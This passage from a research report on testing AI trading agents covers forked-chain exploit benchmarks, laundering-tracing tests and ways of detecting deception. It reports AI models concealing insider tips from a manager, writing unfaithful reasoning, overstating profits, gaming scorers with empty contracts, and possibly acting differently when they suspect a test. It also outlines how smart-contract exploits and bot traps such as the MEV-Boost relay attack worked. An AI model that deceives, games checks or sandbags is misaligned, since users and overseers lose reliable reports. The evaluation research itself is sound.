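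Studies that vary both the model and the software around it (the harness) reach conflicting results. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested four agent designs with five models in two months of simulated trading in two shares and two cryptocurrencies. It concluded that the design mattered more than the model. But on each asset, one design gave exactly the same return with all five models. Either that design left the models nothing to decide or the data were faulty, and both would make models look less important. In another design, changing the model turned a 38.72% loss on Tesla shares into a 21.91% gain.

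*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) reports a test in which four Claude models, all in the same harness, were asked to build programs that predict futures prices. The choice of model explained less than half of the variation between runs with seven of the ten prompts. It explained 18% with the prompt that fully specified the method and 71% with another. The rest was variation between repeated runs, so a small share for the model is not evidence that the harness affected the results.

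In the same experiment, an operator could have prevented a testing error with a better instruction or by choosing Fable 5.1. Some agents checked their programs on randomly chosen days. Neighbouring days share much of the same data, so these checks made the programs look far better than they were. With seven prompts that didn't specify how to check, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made this mistake in 18 of 35 runs, Opus 5.5 in five and Fable 5.1 in none. When the prompt specified a sound method, no agent overestimated its score by much.

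Outside finance, how much the model and the harness matter depends on the task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which switching the harness cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), which ran every combination of five models and several harnesses on 107 medical tasks, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, and particular combinations of the two for another 12%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of programming ability, three models accounted for 2.7% of the variation and three harnesses for 0.3%, while differences between tasks accounted for 32%. These percentages depend on which models and harnesses the researchers included, since the model will seem to matter less when they compare similar models than when they compare a strong one with a weak one.

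DXRG could test its claim more fairly by running several models through the scenarios it has already recorded, using both the early prompt, which led Qwen to invent rules in 57% of decisions to sell, and the final one. If every model invented rules with the early prompt and almost none did with the final prompt, the improvement would be due mostly to the operating layer. If newer models invented no rules with either prompt, the problem would have been mainly with Qwen.

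## Experiments on copies of a blockchain, and what real money adds

DXRG got its best evidence by replaying recorded scenarios with one thing changed, usually the prompt. Researchers can do the same with a whole market by using a forked chain, which is a private copy of a blockchain's state at a chosen block. An agent can trade on the copy, or even steal from it, without affecting anyone's real money.

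Researchers have mostly used forked chains to measure how well models can exploit faulty smart contracts. The results show this ability grew quickly between 2025 and mid-2026, although the scores depend heavily on the set-up. A forked chain is a poor guide to how an agent would perform in a live market, because no one else on it reacts to the agent's actions. Real money changes how the people around an agent behave, but there is no good evidence that it changes the model's own behaviour.

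### How a forked chain works

The researcher chooses a block, such as number 20,000,000 on Ethereum, and gives the number to a program like Anvil, the local blockchain in the free toolkit Foundry. The program creates a copy with the balances, contracts and pools that existed at that block, and the agent sends transactions to it just as it would to Ethereum. Afterwards, the researcher compares the agent's balance with its starting balance and returns the copy to a saved snapshot for the next run. Matter Labs, which documents a version of Anvil for other networks, notes that local changes never reach the real network.

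Scoring is exact because Ethereum's software is deterministic. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) explains that the same starting state and transactions always produce the same result. Two runs from one snapshot can therefore differ only if the agent acts differently.

This gives researchers the control group that live trading lacks. To test whether a warning about fees makes an agent trade less, they could run the agent 100 times from the same block with the warning and 100 times without it. If it buys in 30 of the runs with the warning and 50 of the runs without it, the difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 6.8, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Alpha Arena's organisers could not have rerun their 17 days. The 200 runs cover only one moment in the market, though, so the researchers would need to repeat the test from many blocks.

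Forks can also improve estimates of harm. A researcher can run a block's other transactions with and without the agent's trade and compare what everyone received. This works even for orders that pass through several pools, which are hard to value by hand.

### Simulated theft as a measure of ability

Xiao, Killian and colleagues used forked chains to build SCONE-bench, published in December 2025. They built it in a project for the Anthropic Fellows program and MATS, which train AI safety researchers. The benchmark has 405 contracts that attackers exploited on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the agent received a copy of the chain at a set block, the contract's source code and 60 minutes to find the flaw and write a program that took the money.

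An agent passed if its balance in the chain's own currency (ETH or BNB) rose by at least 0.1. The researchers converted the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack. An agent that took an obscure token had to sell it in the copied pools before the gain counted. This rule avoids the problem with Lobstar Wilde's tokens, which sold for far less than their listed value. But each agent started with a million ETH or BNB, far more than almost any real attacker could spend.

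With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated money. Many of these attacks are described in public write-ups that the models may have read in training, so the results for later attacks are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that attackers hit after 1 June 2025, for $3.7 million. For Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the later attacks are those since March 2025. Together with Opus 4.5, they exploited 19 of 34 contracts, for up to $4.6 million.

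Opus 4.5 made $3.5 million of its $3.7 million from a single contract. GPT-5 exploited the same contract but took only $1.12 million, because it found less of the money exposed to the flaw. Pass/fail scoring would have rated the two models equally on this contract, which is a good argument for scoring in dollars.

The success rate is a better measure of how fast the models improved than the simulated revenue. Over one year, the share of these later contracts that models could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, or 28-fold, while the simulated revenue rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, or 920-fold. Xiao and colleagues calculated that revenue doubled every 1.3 months. But two contracts supplied 92% of the money, and revenue depended mainly on how much a contract held, with no clear link to how complex its code was.

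Every contract in the benchmark had a known flaw, so its revenue figures can't show whether searching for new flaws would pay. To find out, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which would have left an attacker with a profit of about $218.

Xiao and colleagues never tested an exploit on a live chain. They wrote to the developers of the first faulty contract and got no reply, but an anonymous volunteer recovered the money and returned it to its owners. They found no way to contact the developer of the second contract. Four days after the agent found the flaw in it, an attacker independently used that flaw to take about $1,000. The simulation had valued the first flaw at about $2,500, which leaves roughly $1,200 of the simulated total for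 the second, close to the real loss. This was only one small theft, but it is direct evidence that tests on a copy can predict how much someone could take from a live contract.

### Why later scores disagree

In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since the start of the year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for $35 million in revenue, about $15 million more than the next model. The paper estimates that revenue doubled every 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5. With only 12 contracts, one large contract can skew this estimate even more than it could the original one.

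Another benchmark, EVMbench, tests agents on flaws taken mainly from audit competitions, in which people look for mistakes in code. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 flaws and reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the tasks that require a working exploit. These tasks run on a clean local blockchain with no copied market, and some use stand-ins for real contracts.

EVMbench's list of flaws depends on human judgement, which can be wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells security audits, reviewed part of the original list and argued that at least four flaws listed as severe could not be exploited. A list of real thefts is less prone to this error because the flaws behind them have already been exploited.

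Peng and colleagues, two of whom have ties to the security company BlockSec, reran EVMbench in March 2026 with more combinations of models and software. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50% on the exploit tasks, depending on how much reasoning they asked for, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1%. A deterministic blockchain makes each attempt easy to score, but the model can still act differently from one attempt to the next. With 16 exploit tasks and mostly one attempt at each, a few different outcomes can change the ranking.

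They also assembled 22 real attacks that happened after every model they tested had been released. The best agent identified the flaw in 65% of the cases it completed. But when five agents each tried to exploit the 22 flaws on forked chains, all 110 attempts failed.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a larger collection of 541 real attacks on nine blockchains and uses 200 of them in its exploit test. Agents were scored on the share of the real attacker's profit they reproduced, up to 100%. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.7%.

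| Test | Contracts or tasks | Help given to agents | Best exploit result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues | 20 attacked after June 2025 | Source code, a million ETH or BNB, eight attempts | 13 of 20, Opus 4.5 |
| EVMbench, OpenAI | Audited code on a clean local chain | Local test contracts | 71.0%, GPT-5.3-Codex |
| New incidents, Peng and colleagues | 22 attacked after mid-February 2026 | No hints, six hours | 0 of 22 for each of five agents |
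| Updated SCONE-bench, Cheng and colleagues | 12 attacked in 2026 | Eight attempts | 12 of 12, Mythos Preview |
| CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues | 200 past attacks | Type and location of the flaw, repeated checks within 30 minutes | 43.7% of the available score, GPT-5.5 |

Failure on all 22 incidents is the hardest result to explain. One of the agents with this result used Claude Opus 4.6, yet its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench. SCONE-bench allowed eight attempts per contract, which explains part of the gap. But a model that exploits 65% of contracts in eight attempts must succeed in at least 12% of single attempts on average. If the 22 incidents had been as hard as those contracts, such a model would have had at most a 6% chance of failing on all of them with one attempt at each.

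The incidents may have been harder, but the set-up probably mattered too. Peng and colleagues made agents obtain the tokens they needed, while SCONE-bench gave them a large balance of the chain's currency and a tool for finding the best way to trade it. The failure is therefore weak evidence that models could not exploit new contracts in early 2026, and Mythos Preview's result two months later rules out that conclusion for newer models.

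Huang and colleagues also tested for memorisation by comparing older attacks with the 86 that happened in 2025 or later. Opus 4.7's score for identifying flaws fell from 36.3% to 20.9%, while its exploit score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. This makes sense, because a write-up can give away the name of a flaw more easily than a working program. The researchers are probably wrong that all 86 attacks came after every model's training cutoff, because Xiao and colleagues had already given June 2025 as the cutoff for the earlier Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7's training text may therefore have included some of the 86 attacks, and the true effect of memorisation could be larger than these drops suggest.

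Exact scoring doesn't help if the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. An early version of CyberChainBench gave 30% of the marks for any program that compiled, and agents collected them by submitting empty contracts. In a separate task, where agents had to repair a faulty contract, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the repairs also let ordinary users' transactions through. The researchers detected this by replaying past legitimate transactions on the repaired contracts, since these repairs would have looked nearly perfect if tested only against the attacks.

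### Laundering cases as an answer key

Researchers can also use the same public history to test agents that investigate other people's transactions. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from 24 real cases of cryptocurrency laundering between 2018 and 2025. Agents search a fixed collection of 5.05 million Ethereum transfers for the ones that belong to each case, rather than trading on a copied chain.

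An agent starts with the dates of the case and an average of 14 known transfers. It can look up an address's incoming and outgoing transfers, see everything that moved in one transaction, and ask for possible links between payments. After up to 50 rounds, it submits a list of transfers. Fu and colleagues compare the list with labels from two earlier studies, which had traced the money from public reports and known addresses. Precision is the share of submitted transfers that are labelled as laundering, and recall is the share of labelled transfers that the agent submitted.

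In one run per case, GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.8% precision and 59.7% recall. These averages give every case equal weight, and they hide very poor recall in the three largest:

| Case | Labelled transfers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbit | 431,719 | 85.17% | 0.36% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 94.20% | 0.98% |
| PlusToken | 48,074 | 100.00% | 1.88% |
| Average of all 24 cases | 28,814 | 80.82% | 59.74% |

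The three cases contain 98% of the labelled transfers. With all 24 cases pooled, the agent found about 12,000 of 691,539 transfers, or 1.7%. Equal weighting is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the agent would do on a typical case, but a regulator worried about the largest thefts would care more about the pooled figure.

The agent often stopped too early. In the Upbit case, it submitted its answer after 34 of the 50 rounds, having seen only 0.62% of the labelled transfers. The answer format probably also contributed, since a model could hardly write out 431,719 identifiers in one answer. Accepting groups of transfers, or asking where most of the money went, might make the test fairer for large cases.

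In smaller cases, the agent was more likely to find the transfers and then leave them out. For BadgerDAO, it saw all 189 labelled transfers but submitted six, of which one was correct. Its omissions in the Lendf.Me case were easier to defend, because 192 of the 193 labelled transfers it saw and left out had moved no money. Whether those omissions count as mistakes depends on what an investigator needs.

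The agent also loses precision when it finds a genuine laundering transfer that the earlier studies missed, because that transfer has no label. In the Bitpoint case, only 49 of the 648 transfers it submitted had a label. Most of the others were probably unrelated, but the score counts unrelated payments and new discoveries alike as errors. AMLBench's answer key is therefore less reliable than SCONE-bench's, where the balance on the copied chain determines whether an exploit worked.

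AMLBench's records are also fixed, and Fu and colleagues point out that stolen money may keep moving during a real investigation. They suggest releasing the old transfers in order, so that an agent would have to trace the money as it moved. This would test how quickly the agent works, but the thief still couldn't respond to being followed.

### What a copy leaves out

A forked chain has much the same limitation, because its traders, attackers and developers stop acting at the chosen block unless the researcher adds later transactions or simulated traders. Paper trading uses live prices, but the agent's trades don't affect them.

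| Test | Prices change during the test | Agent's trades move prices | Rivals react | Researchers can repeat it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper trading | Yes | No, unless simulated | No | No, but agents can run side by side |
| Forked chain | Only if the researcher changes them | Yes, in the copied pools | Only if simulated | Yes |
| Live trading | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Simulated thefts can look too easy because nobody interferes. On a live chain, a bot might see a profitable transaction in the public mempool, copy it and get there first, as bots did with the attempted rescue in 2020. Another attacker could have emptied the contract a block earlier, or the developers could have paused it. SCONE-bench's dollar figures don't account for any of this, so they are best read as what an agent could have taken if nobody had interfered.

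For ordinary trading, the error can also make an agent look worse. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC and charges no fee. An agent spends 20,000 USDC and gets 9.90 ETH, then waits and spends another 20,000. On the copy, the first purchase has pushed the price up, so the agent gets only 9.71 ETH the second time. On a live chain, other traders would probably have sold ETH into the pool in the meantime, because ETH was now more expensive there than elsewhere. If they brought the price all the way back to where it started, the agent would get 9.90 ETH again. A test on the copy would therefore understate the benefit of splitting a large order and waiting.

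Time is another problem. SCONE-bench's agents had up to 60 minutes, during which the copied market stayed frozen while Ethereum would have added about 300 blocks. This hardly matters for a flaw that has been in a contract for months, but on a live blockchain a price can move before a slow model finishes its answer. OpenAI also says that EVMbench can't test behaviour that depends on precise timing, because its grader replays transactions one after another. Nearly all the attacks in CyberChainBench fit into a single transaction, so even its larger collection barely tests plans that take hours or days.

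Researchers can add some of the missing parts by replaying the next day's transactions, inserting bots that copy profitable trades or making the agent wait for the next block. Each addition brings its own assumptions. Replayed traders place the same orders whatever the agent does, and simulated rivals exploit only the weaknesses their designers thought of.

The errors in paper trading are more clearly biased in one direction, and they probably made the results of DXRG's second fleet look better than they would have been with real trades. A fork would have included the slippage that the fleet's simulation left out, but not seven weeks of new prices. It makes sense to test a trading agent with both. A fork can show whether the agent builds a valid trade and respects its limits, and paper trading can show how it responds to new prices over several weeks, but neither can show what happens once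 somebody has a reason to attack the agent.

Real money gives people a reason to interact with an agent. Freysa's players paid to send messages because they could win the prize pool, and a stranger would have had little to gain from asking Lobstar Wilde for tokens if they had been worthless. Losses can also lead users to rewrite their strategies or withdraw their money. A researcher can script a change to an agent's instructions after a 20% loss, but a user who has actually lost the money may react in a way the researcher didn't expect.

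Some discoveries don't require real money, however. DXRG found several of its agents' errors in test markets before launch. Starting with real funds would have exposed users to those errors without making the errors easier to diagnose.

### Whether the model behaves differently in a test

People sometimes argue for live trials by saying that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The worry is reasonable, and a forked chain can contain many clues that it isn't the live one. In SCONE-bench, the agent connected to a blockchain on its own machine and had a million ETH or BNB in its account. Anvil also comes with ten ready-made development accounts and can add a block as soon as a transaction arrives. A model that knows these tools could recognise the test without being told.

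How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to measure. The exploit benchmarks test whether a model can produce a working attack, and a model that tries its best will show what it can do even if it detects that the money is fake. It could still fail on purpose, so a low score is less informative than a high one. Huang and colleagues switched off safety filters where they could, to measure the most the models could achieve. Their scores are weak evidence of how often an ordinary version of the same model would agree to attack a contract.

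An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters much more if the question is whether it would break its user's limits or take money given the chance. It might obey every rule because it thinks someone is watching. It might also break a rule it would follow elsewhere because it thinks nothing in the test is real. A researcher who saw only the test couldn't tell whether it made the agent look more or less trustworthy than it is.

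Using real funds doesn't guarantee that a model will treat them as real, because it still receives its balance as text. A live contest with equal starting sums and a public ranking may look more like a test than a carefully made copy of a blockchain does. DX Terminal Pro used real ETH, yet its prompt mentioned a tournament. A copy could show an agent a realistic balance, a long transaction history and current prices, but none of these would prove that the money was real.

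None of the real-money trials described so far tested whether the funds changed the model's beliefs. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed a July 2026 cybersecurity test, telling the model that its target was a real person didn't make it attack less often. But the replay didn't involve a funded wallet, and the model may not have believed what it was told.

A proper experiment would vary the money and the description separately. Some agents would trade real funds and others simulated funds. The researchers would tell half of each group that the money was real, and keep the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. They would ask a separate sample of agents whether they thought they were in a test, because asking the same agents during the trial could raise their suspicions.

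If the true rates of rule-breaking were 10% in one group and 20% in another, the researchers would need about 200 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is easy on a copy but harder with real money, since every live run could cost someone money. The first comparison could therefore use only simulated funds and vary what the prompt says about them. If the description made no difference, the researchers could test whether a more realistic copy did. They would need live funds only for clues they could not reproduce on a copy, such as a stranger responding to the agent's trade with another trade.

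## Whether the record can expose deception

A stranger who responds to an agent's trades may be trying to fool it, and an agent may mislead its own user. Deception here means causing a false belief in order to gain something. Software may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense, so fooling a bot or an agent means getting it to act on false information.

Anyone can check an agent's statements about trades the ledger records, such as a claim to have profited from a trade that lost money. An agent or its operator can also mislead others through actions, for example by issuing a token that buyers can't resell. The ledger shows the restriction but usually not the intention behind it. An agent can also give a false reason for a trade. The ledger contains almost no evidence of the real reason, and even the agent's private reasoning may not be enough to establish it.

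### Checking a claimed profit

Suppose an agent trades perpetual futures on an exchange with public records. It tells its user that it made $118.36 on a trade, including $45 of funding. Funding is a regular payment between traders who bet on a rise and traders who bet on a fall, which keeps the contract's price close to the coin's. An evaluator can rebuild the result from the exchange's records:

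| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bought 2 ETH at $3,000, sold at $3,040 | +$80.00 |
| Fee for opening, 0.055% of $6,000 | −$3.30 |
| Fee for closing, 0.055% of $6,080 | −$3.34 |
| Funding received | $0.00 |
| Profit | $73.36 |

The agent's figure is too high by exactly the $45 it claimed to have received in funding. The evaluator can check this without access to the model, but needs a dated copy of the agent's message and a full list of its accounts, because the $45 might have arrived in another wallet.

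Agents in DXRG's second fleet made false claims of this kind. They reported funding income, although the simulated exchange paid no funding on any of its 14,596 fills (completed orders). Barton and colleagues now judge experiments only by results reconstructed from the fills, not by the agents' own profit figures. Outsiders can't see the fleet's simulated trades, but they could run the same check on real trades on a public exchange.

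Another agent in that fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy, which it was still citing three weeks later. Its trades alone would have looked normal. An evaluator needed both the agent's explanation and a dated history of its settings to notice the problem.

### Why error and deception look alike

Neither of these cases is good evidence of deception. Funding is normal on the real Hyperliquid, so a model could have assumed it was receiving some. The deleted strategy may have survived in the agent's notes, and the agent could have followed it in good faith. About two-thirds of the fleet's 77,269 memory operations were compactions, which are supposed to shorten the notes, but 40% of the compactions made them longer.

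Software faults can also produce false statements. In one of DXRG's tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the message carrying the reply was marked as successful. An agent that read only that message would tell its user that a failed trade had gone through, and the ledger record would be the same as if the agent had lied.

To establish deception, an evaluator has to show that the agent had the right information and stood to gain from misreporting it. The direction of the errors is a clue. Suppose an agent makes 20 false profit reports and 18 of them are too high. If errors in both directions were equally likely, 18 or more would be too high in only about one in 5,000 sets of 20. But an agent that always failed to subtract fees would also overstate its profit nearly every time.

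A better test is a replay, in which the evaluator puts the correct profit in the prompt, next to the request for a report, and runs the model again. If the model now reports the correct figure, the original statement was probably a mistake. If it still reports a higher one, ignorance is a much less likely explanation. The test requires the operator's logs and access to the same model.

The evaluator's software can also be wrong. A bug once made DXRG's analysis read only the last message in five-message turns, so an agent that had disclosed a loss in the second message could have seemed to be hiding it.

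### Tokens built as traps

Actions alone can mislead, as when operators pay themselves to make a service look busy. Trap tokens similarly mislead bots that carry out sandwich attacks. These attacks end with a sale, so they fail if the bot can't sell the token it bought.

In 2021 an anonymous developer released Salmonella, a token designed to exploit this. When any address other than its two owner addresses sent the token, the recipient got only 10% of the amount and the rest disappeared, but the contract's log recorded a transfer of the full amount. A bot that bought 100 tokens from a pool the developer had set up would get 10, and when it tried to sell those, only one would reach the pool. The ETH it had paid stayed in the pool.

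The developer then sent bait orders that looked like good targets for a sandwich attack. The fees were just low enough to keep the orders waiting in the mempool, and the developer cancelled any that came close to going through. By the developer's account, one operator's bots lost 68 ETH within hours and another 35 ETH later that night. About 17 other contracts lost smaller amounts. After a few days, the bots' operators had learned to detect the token.

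The contract's code is strong evidence of intent. Some tokens openly charge a tax on transfers, but an honest token has no obvious reason to log the full amount when the recipient gets less. The ledger is weaker evidence about the bait, since an order that its sender cancels in the mempool never gets into a block.

Salmonella also complicates using the ledger as ground truth. The blockchain accurately preserved a false log, because a token's contract writes its own logs and the network doesn't check whether they are true. Such logs can mislead researchers as well as bots. Flashbots' *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* describes a user who swapped $1.44 of ether for an obscure token and could have lost no more than that, but a public dashboard recorded a loss of $1.79 million. An evaluator should therefore measure gains and losses by changes in well-established assets such as ETH or USDC, not by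 an unknown token's logs.

A trap set in June 2026 worked differently and took far more money, about $7.5 million. *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, an analysis by the blockchain security company Blockaid, describes how an attacker built a market of fake tokens and rigged pools for JaredFromSubway, one of Ethereum's busiest sandwich bots. To make trades that looked profitable, the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its tokens. The permissions stayed open, and the attacker later used them to take the tokens.

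The permissions and withdrawals were public, so analysts could work out the method quickly. Identifying the attacker is harder. According to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026), the attacker converted the proceeds into about 4,427 ETH and sent 1,000 ETH through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where money came from.

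### The brothers who baited sandwich bots

In May 2024 US prosecutors charged Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers educated at MIT, with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money. The charges concerned a trap the brothers had set in April 2023, which took in about $25 million in about 12 seconds, according to the IRS announcement *Two brothers arrested for attacking the Ethereum blockchain* (2024).

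The scheme used a flaw in MEV-Boost, the software most Ethereum validators use to let specialist builders fill their blocks. A builder sends its block to an intermediary called a relay. The relay shows the validator only the header, a short summary of the block, and discloses the transactions after the validator signs the header. This is supposed to stop validators from looking inside a block and rearranging it for profit.

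Flashbots' *Post mortem*, which puts the loss at about $20 million, and accounts of the court's opinion describe the steps:

1. The brothers set up a validator in March 2023.
2. When its turn approached, they sent eight bait transactions with no limit on slippage. Several bots planned sandwiches around them, and a builder put these into a block.
3. The validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay checked the signature but not the fields.
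4. Ethereum's nodes rejected the relay's block because the header was invalid, but the relay still gave the validator the full list of transactions.
5. The validator published its own block, in which the brothers' trades broke up the sandwiches. The bots had already bought and could no longer sell at the price they had counted on.

The relay's block would normally have competed with the brothers' version, but it couldn't because it was invalid. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

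A member of Flashbots' chat group reconstructed the attack within nine hours, but the criminal case ended more than three and a half years later. The trial lasted three weeks, and the jurors deliberated for three days without agreeing, according to Bloomberg's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). Prosecutors asked for a new trial to start as early as February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025). Instead, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of all charges on 16 November 2026. The court closed the case, and there will be no retrial, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*.

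More data from the blockchain would not have helped the jury much. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, an opinion piece on the mistrial, points out that nobody disputed what had happened, only whether the brothers had defrauded anyone. Prosecutors argued that they had presented themselves as an honest validator. The defence replied that a validator is only code and can't pose as honest.

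Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could affect what its recipient does. Clarke found that the zeros in the header "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never examined those fields. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she also found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions and noted that no regulated market's rules prohibited what they did.

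| Question | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|
| What did each trader pay and receive? | On the blockchain |
| Who controlled the validator and the bait wallets? | Partly on the blockchain, but their names came from investigators |
| What did the validator sign to get the transactions? | A message to the relay, off-chain |
| Did the zeros influence the relay? | The relay's code |
| Did the brothers plan to hide what they had done? | Off-chain, in alleged web searches and shell companies |
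| Was it fraud? | A legal question that no record of events could answer |

The brothers probably did deceive the bots' operators by the broader definition used here. The bait worked only because the operators' software treated it as a stranger's careless orders, and the brothers profited from that mistake. Clarke did not have to decide this. She wrote that the question was not whether their conduct was "right or moral", and Chowdhary adds that the acquittal doesn't make such schemes legal in general.

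### Whether language models fall for false information

Coded bots and language-model agents can both misread a token, but an agent that searches the web can also act on false articles and posts. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, October 2025) presents CAIA, a test of crypto research intended to measure this danger. The researchers started with more than 10,000 questions from over 3,000 users. Language models removed the unsuitable ones and 92 specialists reviewed the rest, leaving 178 tasks with answers that the researchers could reproduce. The largest group, with 77 tasks, was about analysing blockchain transactions, and none of the 178 tasks involved making a trade.

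Seventeen models attempted each task five times, first from memory and then with 23 tools for searching the web, reading blockchain data and running code. A model's main score was the share of tasks on which its most common answer was right.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.6% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 13.5% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.5% | 44.9% |
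| DeepSeek R1 | 20.8% | 17.4% |

Sixteen people from university blockchain clubs and startups averaged 80% with the tools, but they answered only about 18 tasks, a tenth of the total. With so few tasks, the selection alone could give that average a standard error of up to nine percentage points, so GPT-5's score is not clearly worse than theirs.

The models used Google or Twitter searches for 55.5% of their tool calls and specialised blockchain tools for 35.6%. In one task, the models had to find how many tokens people had launched in a month on Pump.fun, a site for creating tokens. All 17 models failed, although a single call to a data service would have given the answer. According to Dai and colleagues, the models relied on outdated blog posts and social media speculation and never tried the right tool.

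This is good evidence that the models chose their tools badly, but weaker evidence that anyone had deceived them. The researchers did not plant false information or compare answers with and without it. An outdated blog post may have been honest when it was written. Heavy use of web search isn't always a mistake either, because 49 of the tasks involved evaluating projects, and a project's own documents may be the best source for that. A more direct test would be to ask each question twice, with a false post in the search results only one of those times, and count how often the answer changed.

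Dai and colleagues also describe blockchain data as verifiable ground truth. That is reasonable for most of their tasks, but Salmonella's logs would have misled an agent that trusted them, even though logs are the kind of source the paper recommends.

CAIA's scores are also out of date, because every model in the test is from 2025 or earlier and models have improved a great deal since. The scores show how those models did research, but not how easily someone could fool a current agent. GPT-6 Astra's results in AMLBench, the test on laundering cases, are newer but don't show this either, because that test used a fixed collection of real transfers with no false articles or posts.

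### Stated reasons and real ones

The best-known demonstration of an agent hiding its reason for a trade used a simulation with no blockchain. In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. They had GPT-4 manage shares for an invented company. Its manager wrote to the model that the company was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague then told the model about an unannounced merger.

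The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it bought the shares in roughly three-quarters of the runs. When it reported to the manager, it usually left out the tip and gave another reason, such as market trends. In its private reasoning, it often described the tip as inside information and wrote that it would conceal it.

If the same thing happened on a public blockchain, an outsider would see a well-timed purchase, which could also come from luck or good research. A log of the messages the agent received would show that it had the tip. That would disprove a claim that it knew nothing about the merger, but it wouldn't prove that the agent bought because of the tip. The agent's private reasoning was the most direct evidence of its motive and of its plan to hide it.

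GPT-4 is several generations old, and the experiment used one artificial scenario, so its rates don't apply to current agents. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a much broader study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in 26 kinds of test. Special training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. The lower rate may therefore overstate how much the training would help in real use. The researchers could not have found this problem from a record of the models' actions alone.

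Private reasoning can be incomplete as well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The absence of a tip from a log is therefore weak evidence that the tip had no influence.

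DXRG found a related gap between what its agents wrote and what they did. It told them to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange liquidated a position, hoping that this would make them more careful. They stated the distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but the positions were no smaller. Positions opened with the calculation were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents did the calculation when they already intended to trade aggressively, and they may well be right. Nothing here suggests that the agents were lying, but a reader of the logs could easily have mistaken the calculation for caution.

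Researchers can sometimes look inside a model instead of relying on the text it produces. Barton and colleagues trained a detector to predict liquidations from the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, as it read the same text as the trading agents. When the detector flagged the riskiest 10% of positions, it caught 71 of 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a method that used ordinary trading data, but the improvement appeared only once the small model had read the order itself. The agents' trades also came from a different model, which DXRG could reach only through another company's servers. The detector may help screen orders, but it can't show what was happening inside the trading model when that model chose them.

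A more practical way to test a stated reason is to replay the decision with and without the supposed cause, as in the forked-chain test of a fee warning. If the agent in the insider-trading example bought the shares in 75 of 100 runs with the tip and 5 of 100 without it, the tip caused most of the purchases, whatever the agent told its manager. The evaluator would need the complete prompt, the same version of the model and enough runs to account for the model's randomness. For most agents that trade on public blockchains, only the operator can meet all these requirements.

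## Ethical and legal limits of testing with real money

An operator who wants better evidence than its old logs provide can run a new trial with real money, but other people may lose money as a result. Settled trades are very hard to reverse, and the people on the other side usually don't know they are part of a test.

A trial is easiest to justify when researchers risk their own money, the agent trades in ordinary ways, and code outside the model enforces the agent's limits. Trials with users' money need more safeguards, even if the users know the risk. Letting an agent exploit strangers is very hard to justify, because researchers can learn most of the same things on a forked chain.

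### Who can get hurt

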